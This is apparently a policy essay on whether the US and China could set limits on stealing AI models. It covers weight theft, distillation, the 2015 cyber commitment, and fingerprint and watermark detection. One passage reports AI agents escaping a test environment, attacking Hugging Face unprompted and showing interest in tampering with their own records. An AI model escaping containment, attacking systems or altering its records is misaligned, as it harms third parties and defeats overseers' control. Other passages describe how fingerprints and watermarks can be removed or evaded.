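In November 2015 the leaders of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, affirmed in almost the same words that no country should conduct or support such theft. They left out "knowingly", which made the principle stricter, but wrote "should" where Obama and Xi had written "will". The White House (2015) presented the statement as building on the agreement with Xi. The G20 statement gave other governments a standard to cite, but no new way to detect a breach.

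### Did the thefts stop?

The best-known evidence comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. The company reviewed the activity of 72 groups it suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese interests. It found 262 network break-ins by these groups from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. Its information came from its own investigations and from the networks it monitored for customers, so it could not see every victim.

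FireEye recorded more than 70 Chinese intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). A Reuters report in Fortune, *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), put the drop at 90 per cent in two years and said that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. Intrusions fell further just before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought this drop might have been an attempt to avoid bad publicity. Intrusions continued after the visit, when 13 groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. In April and May 2016, three groups entered the networks of four companies connected with semiconductors, although FireEye did not see them take any data.

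The national-security blog emptywheel (2016) complained that FireEye did not say where the fall had occurred, and that the figures might rise as victims discovered old break-ins. The missing breakdown is the bigger problem, because the commitment covered only commercial theft and FireEye counted intrusions of every kind. Late discovery would affect the last few months most, so the start of the decline is more reliable than its apparent size. In June 2016 an American official quoted by NDTV was not yet ready to say that China was fully complying.

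By 2018 the American government had decided that it was not. In a 215-page report that March, the US Trade Representative, who handles trade disputes, said that China had conducted and supported intrusions into American companies for over a decade, according to Asia Times. In November the office added that the thefts had "increased in frequency and sophistication" since March, as FreightWaves reported. Part of its evidence was a security company's finding that attacks on manufacturers had risen sharply, which does not by itself show who was attacking or why. The Trade Representative was also arguing for tariffs, so its reports are less neutral than FireEye's count, which showed a decline in the threat that the company sold protection against.

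In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three people linked to Boyusec, a Chinese security company, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble. They alleged that one of the three had taken files on Trimble's satellite-navigation technology in early 2016, after the 2015 commitment, but they did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering it. In December 2018 prosecutors charged two alleged members of a hacking group called APT10, and this time they said that the hackers had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. The group had broken into companies that manage other firms' computers, and through them could reach the customers' networks. American officials said the hacking violated the commitment. China rejected the accusations, and no court has tested the evidence because the defendants never stood trial.

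### Why the intrusions fell

There are at least four explanations for the decline, and each fits part of the record.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| **The commitment** | Known intrusions stayed low for months afterwards, and China sent senior officials to the follow-up talks | The decline began more than a year earlier |
| **Indictments and the threat of sanctions** | The decline began soon after the charges of May 2014 | The threat of sanctions came only in 2015 |
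| **Military reorganisation** | Xi was centralising China's hacking units and punishing officials who used state resources for themselves | The largest changes came at the end of 2015 |
| **Better concealment** | One group replaced many of its tools after a report exposed them in late 2014 | Another group kept the same tools from mid-2014 to June 2016 |

FireEye saw the promise as one of a series of large changes that had begun years earlier. It credited Xi's reforms, American pressure and the public exposure of Chinese hackers. FireEye had some stake in crediting public exposure, since it had exposed a Chinese military hacking unit in 2013. Kevin Mandia, its new chief executive, also cited the threat of sanctions and said that the causes had "all contributed to a positive result".

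The commitment came too late to have caused the early decline, but it may have helped to keep intrusions low. The other explanations are compatible. American pressure could have given Xi a reason to reduce the thefts, while his reforms gave him more control over the people committing them. His control was incomplete, because the 72 groups seem to have included contractors, patriotic hackers and criminals as well as soldiers. Some of the work may also have moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were harder to catch. The APT10 charges support this, since prosecutors dated the campaign against computer-management companies to 2014, when FireEye's count began to fall.

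If American threats caused the decline, intrusions should have fallen faster in the United States than in countries that had made no threats. FireEye reported a combined decline for the United States and 25 other countries, which doesn't show whether this happened.

Fischerkeller and Harknett think the commitment failed because the two governments bargained openly, when they should have bargained through operations. The evidence for this is weak. The hackers were busier before 2015, when there was no explicit commitment, than just after it was made. Fischerkeller and Harknett could answer that the United States was too passive then for tacit bargaining to work. But the Trade Representative reported more theft in late 2018, when persistent engagement was already American policy, although the policy was too new for a fair test.

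### Spying for security and stealing for business

The 2015 commitment divided espionage by purpose. China could take American personnel files to find spies, but not an American company's designs to help a Chinese competitor. Clapper's reaction to the personnel theft shows that American officials took this distinction seriously even when it put them at a disadvantage.

However, a victim sees what an intruder took but seldom learns what the intruder's government did with it. FireEye often saw groups take data, such as navigation technology, that was equally useful for military and economic purposes, and it could not classify these thefts without knowing who would use the data. In his order for action on the Trade Representative's findings (Federal Register, 2018), President Trump said that the thefts supported both China's military modernisation and its economic development. That claim made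 the thefts sound more serious, but also made it less clear how many of them had broken the commitment.

The same doubt applies to American spying. In 2013 Brazilian television reported that the NSA had spied on Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company. Clapper replied that the United States gathered economic intelligence but did not steal trade secrets for American companies, which Petrobras had no way to check. Chinese officials might also have thought this distinction too convenient for the United States, which was good at spying for security and had fewer state-owned companies to help.

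The line suits an AI model even less well than it suits navigation software, which has a limited range of uses. One copy of a general-purpose model's weights can help a company write programs, an intelligence agency search intercepted messages, and an army find weaknesses in enemy networks. A government accused of stealing the weights could say that it took them for national security, and this might be true on the day of the theft. If it passed the model to its companies a year later, the two sides might never agree on what it had originally intended. The wording also leaves open whether distillation counts as theft, which came into dispute in 2026.

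A ban on copying weights for any purpose would avoid the question of intent. But both governments would have to give up a kind of spying that they deliberately did not restrict in 2015. The United States, for instance, could not copy a closed Chinese model even to find out whether it endangered American networks.

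## Where could a line against model theft be drawn?

The United States and China could try to rule out the copying of model weights, unauthorised distillation, the theft of training methods, or the recruitment of insiders at AI companies. If Schelling was right that "none" is easier to share than "some", a good limit has to make clear what "none" means. Both governments also have to draw the boundary in the same place. Little legitimate conduct should fall close to it, because a victim can easily mistake innocent acts there for breaches.

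| Proposed limit | Is "none" well defined? | Would both sides see the same boundary? | Legitimate conduct close by |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No copying of weights** | Yes, except when weights arrive through a third party | Probably, but neither has had to say | Downloading open-weight models, running closed ones under contract |
| **No unauthorised distillation** | No, because companies decide what they authorise | No, as they showed in 2026 | Most distillation |
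| **No theft of training methods** | Only when someone takes files | In part | Reading papers, studying released models, independent discovery |
| **No recruitment of insiders** | Only for serving employees who pass on secrets | Doubtful | Hiring from rivals and from abroad |

### Methods and people

Taking a file that describes a company's training methods is a clear enough breach. In 2024 the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The files were about the hardware and software Google uses to train its models, not any model's weights. Steptoe's *FBI Warns of Evolving Tactics in Trade Secret Theft and Economic Espionage* notes that American prosecutors have since won their first conviction for the theft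 of confidential AI technology for a foreign adversary.

Methods can spread without stolen files. Researchers publish papers, talk at conferences and work out some of what a rival did by studying a model it has released. If a Chinese developer starts using a technique that an American company had kept secret, it may have stolen the technique or discovered it independently, and the finished model may look the same either way. The American and Chinese governments promised in 2015 not to steal trade secrets by hacking to help their companies, so a limit on stealing methods has a published text behind it. It is also open to the old dispute about whether a theft was intended to help companies.

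A limit on recruiting insiders would be hard to separate from a limit on ordinary hiring, which is one of the main ways AI companies acquire knowledge. In April 2026 American senators wrote to nine technology companies about Chinese espionage, asking how many Chinese nationals each company employed and how many of them had privileged access to weights (Axios, *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*, 2026). They also asked whether the companies could stop Chinese actors from stealing their models (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). These are reasonable security questions, but a count of Chinese employees mostly measures lawful hiring rather than recruitment by spies.

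American companies also disagree with each other about where hiring becomes spying. In July 2026, Fortune described one of the claims in Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI as "recruiting-as-espionage".

The two governments could adopt a narrower rule against paying a current employee to hand over secrets. But intelligence agencies have long recruited insiders, and the 2015 promise on hacking did not cover theft by bribery. If the rule protected only AI companies, the governments would also have to list them and decide whether to include chip designers, cloud companies and university laboratories.

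### How much distillation is too much?

Distillation is a common and mostly uncontroversial technique. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the think tank Center for a New American Security, gives the examples of Black Forest Labs, an image-model developer that distilled its best model into smaller ones, and OpenAI, which offers customers tools for distilling its models. American officials object to distillation that is done on a very large scale or without the model owner's permission, so a limit would have to depend on scale or permission.

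The scale of copying offers no obvious place to draw a line. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and turned them into 10,750 training examples, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Google has described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, and Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. The first case looks like research and the last like an industrial operation, but no number between them stands out as a limit. A rule against copying "on an industrial scale" therefore has the same weakness as a rule that allows a few small nuclear weapons.

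The largest campaigns were certainly large. CNAS cites an estimate that Anthropic's figure represents 150 to 400 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. If the three companies took equal shares, each got about 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used in one stage of training its R1 model. (CNAS describes the difference as "orders of magnitude", which overstates it.)

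Permission is a better test because it is a difference in kind. However, the companies that own the models decide what to permit. OpenAI restricts the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids it without permission. American companies also refuse to serve some countries. If the Chinese government accepted this test, it would be committing to enforce rules that foreign companies could rewrite whenever they liked.

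American definitions also tend to cover only one side's conduct. CNAS defines adversarial distillation as extracting capabilities at scale, through unauthorised access to American systems, to develop models for a foreign adversary. An American company that did the same to a Chinese model would not meet this definition, so two rivals could not adopt it as a mutual limit, though it may be a sensible basis for protecting American companies.

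### The dispute of 2026

In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models (ITPro, *What is AI distillation?*). In February 2026, OpenAI complained to Congress about DeepSeek, and Anthropic made a similar accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax (Defense One, 2026). On 15 April, Representative Bill Huizenga introduced H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, in the House of Representatives (The Next Web). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The bill would require the government to assess these extraction campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow it to sanction them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*).

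The next day, 23 April, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios issued a memorandum called NSTM-4. He accused foreign entities, "principally based in China", of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He promised to help American companies defend themselves but did not name any Chinese company.

In July US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu and warned that some of the conduct could amount to intellectual-property theft. According to an American official who spoke to Reuters, the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They also said they were open to acting where conduct did amount to such theft, but made no concrete commitments.

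On 23 July the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions over distillation that would "cross the line into IP theft". The two governments were now using the same term for what was forbidden, and Bessent's wording implied that some distillation was acceptable. But neither had said which distillation counted as theft, and Reuters points out that distillation itself is not illegal.

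On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made much more detailed accusations in an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but accuse six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of using it maliciously. They think this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". Even if they are right, a government can be aware of something it did not order, so it is unclear whether a limit between governments would have covered the companies' conduct.

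Some of the details make it harder to see where the United States draws the line. The agencies list gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had released for anyone to use, among the models that Moonshot allegedly distilled. They also list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025, although Anthropic did not release it until September 2025. These oddities make the main accusation easier for China to dismiss, though they don't refute it.

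China rejected the advisory. Its embassy in Washington called the American complaint a deliberate attack on the progress of China's AI industry, and a foreign ministry spokeswoman called the accusations unfounded, as CNN reported. The commerce ministry also claimed that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro.

A shared grievance could in principle help two rivals settle on a limit, since each would gain from the other's restraint. But the Chinese complaint may be about conduct that Chinese companies had allowed. Many Chinese models are open-weight, and DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly permits distillation.

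The two countries' AI industries are also closely connected. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. In a joint report on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House China committee found that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. A Chinese developer could therefore buy some of its training data from one American company while distilling another's model without permission.

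Reuters published the fullest account of Chinese practice on 17 November, after reviewing more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. It found that distillation of American models had spread from research into industry. The government documents encouraged distillation but did not tell companies to distil American models. Eight Chinese agencies had included support for distillation in a manufacturing policy in January, three months before NSTM-4.

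One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Chinese developers had asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of the models' output for training begins. If this is right, the companies that would have to respect the limit could not tell where it was.

China also has a reason to call the boundary unclear, because its companies benefit from distillation. An American official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. CNAS, which regards distillation as a serious threat, acknowledges that nobody can measure its effect precisely. Doing so would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without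 the distilled data. If the benefit is as large as American officials believe, Chinese companies might have resisted even a clear limit.

American companies have tried to make distillation harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* in Tom's Hardware. If Chinese companies distil less as a result, they will have been stopped rather than persuaded to hold back.

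### Why copying weights is a clearer breach

An outsider either has a closed model's weights or does not, and a compressed or retrained copy still counts as a copy. A government that took one model's weights could not plausibly call this a small extension of normal business. Cloud companies run some closed models under contract with their developers, but a rival government has no ordinary reason to hold the weights of one. China's reported offer to act on intellectual-property theft would also be easier to test on weight theft, because taking a company's files is much closer to the usual meaning of theft than asking its model questions.

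The difficult cases involve third parties. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA on an internet forum, although Meta had shared them only with approved researchers. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an old model. Nobody has shown that a state was behind either leak, but a government could obtain weights through a leak like these, or buy them from criminals, without breaking into anything itself.

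A limit would therefore have to cover acquiring and using stolen weights as well as copying them. But a government could hardly be expected to ignore weights that everyone else had already downloaded, so the two sides might have to drop the limit for a model once its weights were public.

Many cases of distillation have been reported but few thefts of weights are known, according to Alper's Reuters article *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask for data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their weights. He warned that China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click by stealing an advanced model.

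Hackers are interested in AI companies. In June 2026 CrowdStrike, which sells protection against hacking, linked Chinese hackers to more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored targeted attacks on technology companies, according to The Washington Times (2026). Google's analysts wrote in September that hackers with a range of motives had gone after "proprietary AI models and source code". Press accounts of the two reports do not name a frontier model whose weights a state had stolen.

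In October, criminals broke into Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, and took datasets and other AI-related data. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, does not mention stolen weights or a foreign government.

With so few known cases, neither government has shown how it would respond to the theft of a frontier model's weights. Neither has punished or let pass a well-known theft, so neither can learn from the other's past responses where the limit lies. The lack of cases could reflect good security or thefts that nobody has noticed or admitted, so it is not evidence of restraint.

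Still, a limit is easier to set before a practice becomes established. American agencies say Chinese companies had been distilling American models since at least late 2024, more than a year before NSTM-4. By the time the White House objected, these companies had something to give up. As far as anyone knows, no company or government depends on stolen weights in the same way.

American politicians may be weakening this advantage by treating distillation as theft too. H.R. 8283 has "model theft" in its title but targets companies that extract capabilities by querying models. The House China committee also wanted the government to "treat model extraction as industrial espionage", according to *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. If China expects the same punishment for distilling a model as for copying its weights, it has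 less reason to stop at distillation. Separate names and penalties would make it clearer that copying weights is a more serious step.

### The lines the two presidents did name

After President Trump and Xi Jinping's September 2026 summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. One government might use such a channel to ask the other about a suspected theft, but the channel would not set rules for what either side may do.

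Their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November came closer to setting a limit. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. The Chinese state news agency, Xinhua, was less specific. It reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

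"No major operation without a human" is less clear than "no copying of weights", although it too sounds like a limit of zero. An officer who spends two seconds approving a target chosen by a machine is involved in some sense, and the two governments may disagree about which operations are major. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had affirmed a narrower limit, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which at least applies to a recognisable class of weapon.

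The presidents may have been able to name such a vague limit because neither government wants a machine to start a war. Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition". The situation is close to Harmony, in which neither side is tempted to cheat and the exact boundary matters less. A limit on stealing models would restrict competition, so both governments would have more reason to argue about where it lay.

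Before the Shenzhen meeting, Reuters had described distillation as a source of friction, but reports from the days after the meeting mention no understanding on distillation or stolen weights. Bessent said the presidents had not discussed spying allegations involving Nvidia's former chief executive either. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

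## Could a state see that its model was stolen, and by whom?

A ban on copying weights would be clear, but a government could still break it in secret or fail to stop someone else from breaking it.

### Who might steal a model

A limit on model theft would involve more than the United States and China, even though they lead in AI. Many other actors could steal models, and the two governments control some of them much better than others.

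A government can bind its own intelligence services most easily, because they take orders, but these services also buy help from outside contractors. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the web domains of a scanning tool and a relay network that a group of Chinese contractors had built. The group worked for a company whose clients included both China's Ministry of State Security and its army, according to *Dark models* (Lee 2026). Investigators who traced a stolen model to such a contractor would still not know which client had ordered the theft, or whether either had. One contractor that sells hacking software has only about ten employees, according to The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*.

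Insiders may work for a government, a company or themselves. An understanding between the United States and China would not bind anyone in a third country. In October 2026, American prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a Reuters investigation (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, The Indian Express), he often communicated with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to hire him for an AI company about to start in Saudi Arabia.

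It would not bind criminals either. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes how the security company Symantec set up a decoy AI service and caught hackers who use other people's models to plan and run break-ins. These hackers use models without permission and do not steal the weights, but a gang with a copy of the weights would probably find buyers.

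AI is also making it easier for small groups to break in. In July three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to get into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there into some of OpenAI's internal systems. They reported what they found. As such tools improve, the victim of a theft will have more suspects to consider.

### What Beijing knew and what Washington controls

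In their September advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that the practice took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". This wording does not show that officials ordered it, paid for it or could have stopped it, and "likely" leaves open that they did not know about it. The 2015 promise covered theft that a government conducts or knowingly supports, so knowing about theft without supporting it would not have broken the promise.

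Reciprocity depends more on whether Beijing could stop the companies, because American retaliation would then give it a reason to do so. It probably could. In July Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. A government that can cut its companies off from foreign customers can presumably also punish them for copying foreign models, if it finds out.

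China's 2017 intelligence law obliges companies to help secretly with intelligence work if asked, as the security company Armis points out in *China's AI Surge* (2025). This makes it hard for an outsider to treat any Chinese company as purely private. However, the law does not show that the state has asked a particular company for help.

Chinese officials have grounds for a similar doubt about Washington. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. No human had told them to attack. OpenAI had launched around 1,200 agents, and at least a fifth showed an interest in tampering with their own records, according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*. The research lab Transluce later reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website in May and June, but it could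 not confidently link them to OpenAI, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

Suppose agents like these copied a model from a Chinese developer. The American government could truthfully say that nobody had ordered the theft, much as the German soldier blamed the Prussian guns, but China would have little reason to believe it. China's security minister, Chen Yixin, already regards two American models as a danger to his country's infrastructure, although he has not accused anyone of using them against China (Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). ChinaTalk describes a "de facto" system under which the White House approves frontier models before release. This gives the government some control over American companies, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a company's own tests, which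 a rule about releases might not cover.

### Noticing the break-in

Copying a model leaves the original in place, so its owner finds nothing missing. The owner can still discover the theft by noticing the intruder, spotting the copy as it leaves, or recognising the model when someone uses it.

A 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to attack model weights and set out five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. In the Reuters investigation from November 2026, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anyone with access to its code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Three said that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools.

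OpenAI replied that it now reviews these tools regularly and keeps its most sensitive work and its model weights elsewhere, under tighter control. The lapses Reuters describes therefore exposed training methods more than weights. In August one of OpenAI's executives moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

Companies vary in how fast they notice intruders. In October the start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that its AI agents had needed less than 12 hours to find ways to internal messages, meeting transcripts and salaries. They got in through other companies' business software after failing for several days to breach Anthropic's own software, according to Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*. Anthropic says that its monitoring had noticed the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it closed the access the same day, and that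 Cathedral reached no code or weights. Anthropic also thought Cathedral had exaggerated the danger, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post report. Cathedral was working under a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses, so it had less reason to hide than a spy would.

The recorder at OpenAI lay in the conference room for days before anyone found it, according to *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, Lebanon24's summary of a Vox report. OpenAI has seen no sign that the engineer improperly obtained weights. Spies who get jobs at a lab may not need to break in. Before its stock-market listing in November, Anthropic told investors that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try (Constantin 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

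Governments can take much longer to act. The Chinese contractors had been working since 2018. The Justice Department seized their domains almost two years after they broke into American energy laboratories and the National Institutes of Health, though investigators may have known about the intrusions for some time before the seizure.

Copying a model may be easier to detect than the intruder, because a frontier model's weights can take up terabytes and a company can watch for large transfers. But developers also move weights between their own data centres, and an insider's copying may look like ordinary work. Nobody can say what share of thefts a developer would notice, since the public record includes only intruders who were detected or confessed.

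### Recognising a stolen model by its answers

If the thief lets other people use the model, its owner may be able to recognise it. *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes a fingerprint, which usually comes from a model's own characteristics, from a watermark, which someone adds deliberately. Some tests examine a suspect model's weights or internal signals, while others use only its answers, which may be all the owner can get.

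*SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two models respond similarly to small changes in a question. The researchers ask both models four programming questions, then repeat the questions with neighbouring letters swapped in five words. A copy should respond to the misspellings in much the same way as the original. They tried this on 13 source models and 149 suspects, including fine-tuned versions (copies trained further) and compressed ones.

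The test caught 40 per cent of the derived models when it was set to raise a false alarm for 1 per cent of unrelated ones. No other test that used only answers and needed no training did better. A method that uses the internals of the suspect model caught 63 per cent.

At these rates, a positive result would be weak evidence for an accusation. If a government tested 10,000 models and 100 of them were stolen copies, the test would correctly flag 40 copies but wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,900 models, so only 29 per cent of the models it flagged would be stolen. Looking inside the models would raise this to 39 per cent. A government with other evidence that a particular model was stolen could put more trust in a positive result.

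A thief can also weaken a fingerprint by training the copy further. *KinGuard* (2026) reports results for two fingerprints that researchers planted in Meta's LLaMA 2. One worked 68 per cent of the time before further training and 56 to 60 per cent afterwards, depending on the training data. The other's success rate fell from 62 per cent to between 34 and 48 per cent.

Newer fingerprints may last better. *KinGuard*'s own method worked 69 to 100 per cent of the time after the same training. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) reports recovering a planted signature every time from three open-weight models, after every change it tested. But a method's inventors choose which changes to test, and a thief may make different ones. A survey, *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), lists fine-tuning, merging models and distillation among the things that can weaken fingerprints based on internal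 signals, and says such methods may not reliably tell closely related models apart.

A government also has to convince others that the match is genuine. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) warn in *SELF* that many existing methods allow false claims, in which someone passes off an independent model as a copy of their own. An accused state could say the accuser had done this. The test in *SELF* resists such claims, but it requires the suspect model's weights, which a guilty government would be unlikely to hand over.

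These tests work only if the owner can query the suspect model, which it cannot do when an intelligence agency runs the stolen weights on its own computers. The owner's government might still learn of the theft from its spies.

### Distillation leaves more evidence

Someone who distils a closed model has to send questions to the developer's servers. Signs of distillation include accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that reach their limits almost at once, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. But American agencies say that Chinese companies send requests through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide the requests' origin.

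The developer can also watermark its model's answers by using a secret key to influence the choice of words. A model trained on enough of this text picks up a trace of the pattern. Anthropic has watermarked the text of new Claude models since August 2026, according to *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026). The paper's test, developed at Meta, checks whether a suspect model's text fits the real key better than many decoy keys. The table shows how many distilled models the test caught when allowed one false alarm in 1,000, and what share of its alarms would be right if one model in 100 had been distilled.

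| Test and watermark | Distilled models caught | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| **New test, easier watermark** | 79% | 89% |
| **New test, harder watermark** | 45% | 82% |
| **Older test, easier watermark** | 29% | 75% |
| **Older test, harder watermark** | 1.3% | 12% |

A low rate of false alarms makes an accusation much safer, even if the test misses half the culprits. But Chang and colleagues also found that further training on unmarked text weakens the trace in a model's answers, although the trace remains in the weights. Cyber Security News reports that researchers linked to Chinese military cyber units have worked on removing watermarks while keeping what the copy has learned. Such a watermark is also less useful against weight theft, because a thief who runs the model with different software may be able to leave the watermark out.

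Researchers can sometimes identify the model a suspect was distilled from without a watermark. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a suspect model with an earlier version of itself to see which other model's answers it had moved towards. In tests with a single source, they identified it almost perfectly, but they needed the probability the suspect assigned to each word, which companies do not always reveal. They also caution that many models have already learned from one another. Two models may therefore resemble each other because both learned from a third.

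Investigators can run stronger tests for distillation on open-weight models than on closed ones, and *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) presents one such test. Many Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American ones are closed, so American investigators can check Chinese companies for distillation more easily than Chinese investigators can check American companies.

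### Tracing the thief

A victim that has found a theft still has to work out who committed it. Lee argues that AI is making this harder. Anthropic and OpenAI report on criminals who misuse their models, but the developers of Chinese models do not, so attacks that use Chinese models are harder to trace and stop. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer has nothing to report. North Korea's Kimsuky hackers already use their own offline AI, according to *Свой офлайн-ИИ вместо ChatGPT* (Antipov, 2026).

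In July, AI agents spent four days attacking Taiwanese government systems and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli company that described the attack, could not tell which model the attackers had used, and Taiwan's digital ministry did not name a culprit. Knowing the model would not have proved who was responsible, since anyone can download DeepSeek's models.

Investigators often identify hackers by grouping attacks that share tools and habits. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, expects this to become much harder now that a Chinese group is using AI to expand its collection of malware. According to Lawfare, Chinese hackers are also moving to networks of hijacked household devices, sometimes run by third parties. Several groups may use the same network, so the address an attack comes from is weak evidence of who is behind it.

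The Hugging Face case shows that a victim may depend on a confession to identify its attacker. The company announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack, and days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #78*). A government that had stolen a rival's model would be unlikely to confess.

A longer list of suspects weakens any single clue. In the earlier example with three equally likely suspects, an accusation based on a fairly good test was right two-thirds of the time. With six, it would be right only 44 per cent of the time. If a Chinese ministry, a Chinese company, a contractor, a criminal gang, another state and an insider working alone seem equally likely, the United States has too little reason to punish China based on that test.

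### What companies share

Companies usually see evidence of a theft before governments do. On 6 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, announced that they would share information about Chinese industrial espionage through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. They plan to jointly detect and publicly report attempts to steal their technology, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026).

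Companies that compare internet addresses, query volumes and timing can discover that problems each had thought isolated are part of one campaign. Such comparisons are most useful against distillation, which involves a stream of requests to several companies. A theft of weights may happen only once, at one company, and leave little for the others to recognise.

Competition law also makes the companies cautious about sharing information. American regulators said in 2014 that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law unless it revealed business details or affected prices. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed a centre where AI companies could share threats with one another and the government, but in February 2026 an official said there was no timeline for it. The White House promised in its April memorandum that the government would share intelligence with the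 companies (New Kerala's *US flags industrial-scale AI model distillation by Chinese firms* (2026)).

A company may also prefer to keep a theft quiet, especially if it is about to sell shares. Its government may then learn of the breach late or not at all, and cannot retaliate until it does.

### What the formulas require

The earlier thresholds treated missed breaches and late discovery separately, but a stolen model could involve both. Suppose that State A steals in every round, and that State B discovers each theft with probability q, but only L rounds later. B then punishes A permanently. Combining the two conditions, A holds back if

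δᴸq/(1 − δ + δq) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the usual payoffs, this gives

q ≥ (1 − δ)/(2δᴸ − δ),

provided that 2δᴸ is greater than δ. Otherwise the discovery comes too late to deter A, even if B discovers every theft. The table shows the share of thefts that B must both discover and trace to A. It takes a round to be half a year, and both this and the values of δ are purely illustrative.

| Delay before punishment | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 |
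|---|---|---|---|
| **6 months** | 33% | 11% | 5% |
| **1 year** | 67% | 14% | 6% |
| **2 years** | Impossible | 24% | 7% |
| **3 years** | Impossible | 61% | 10% |

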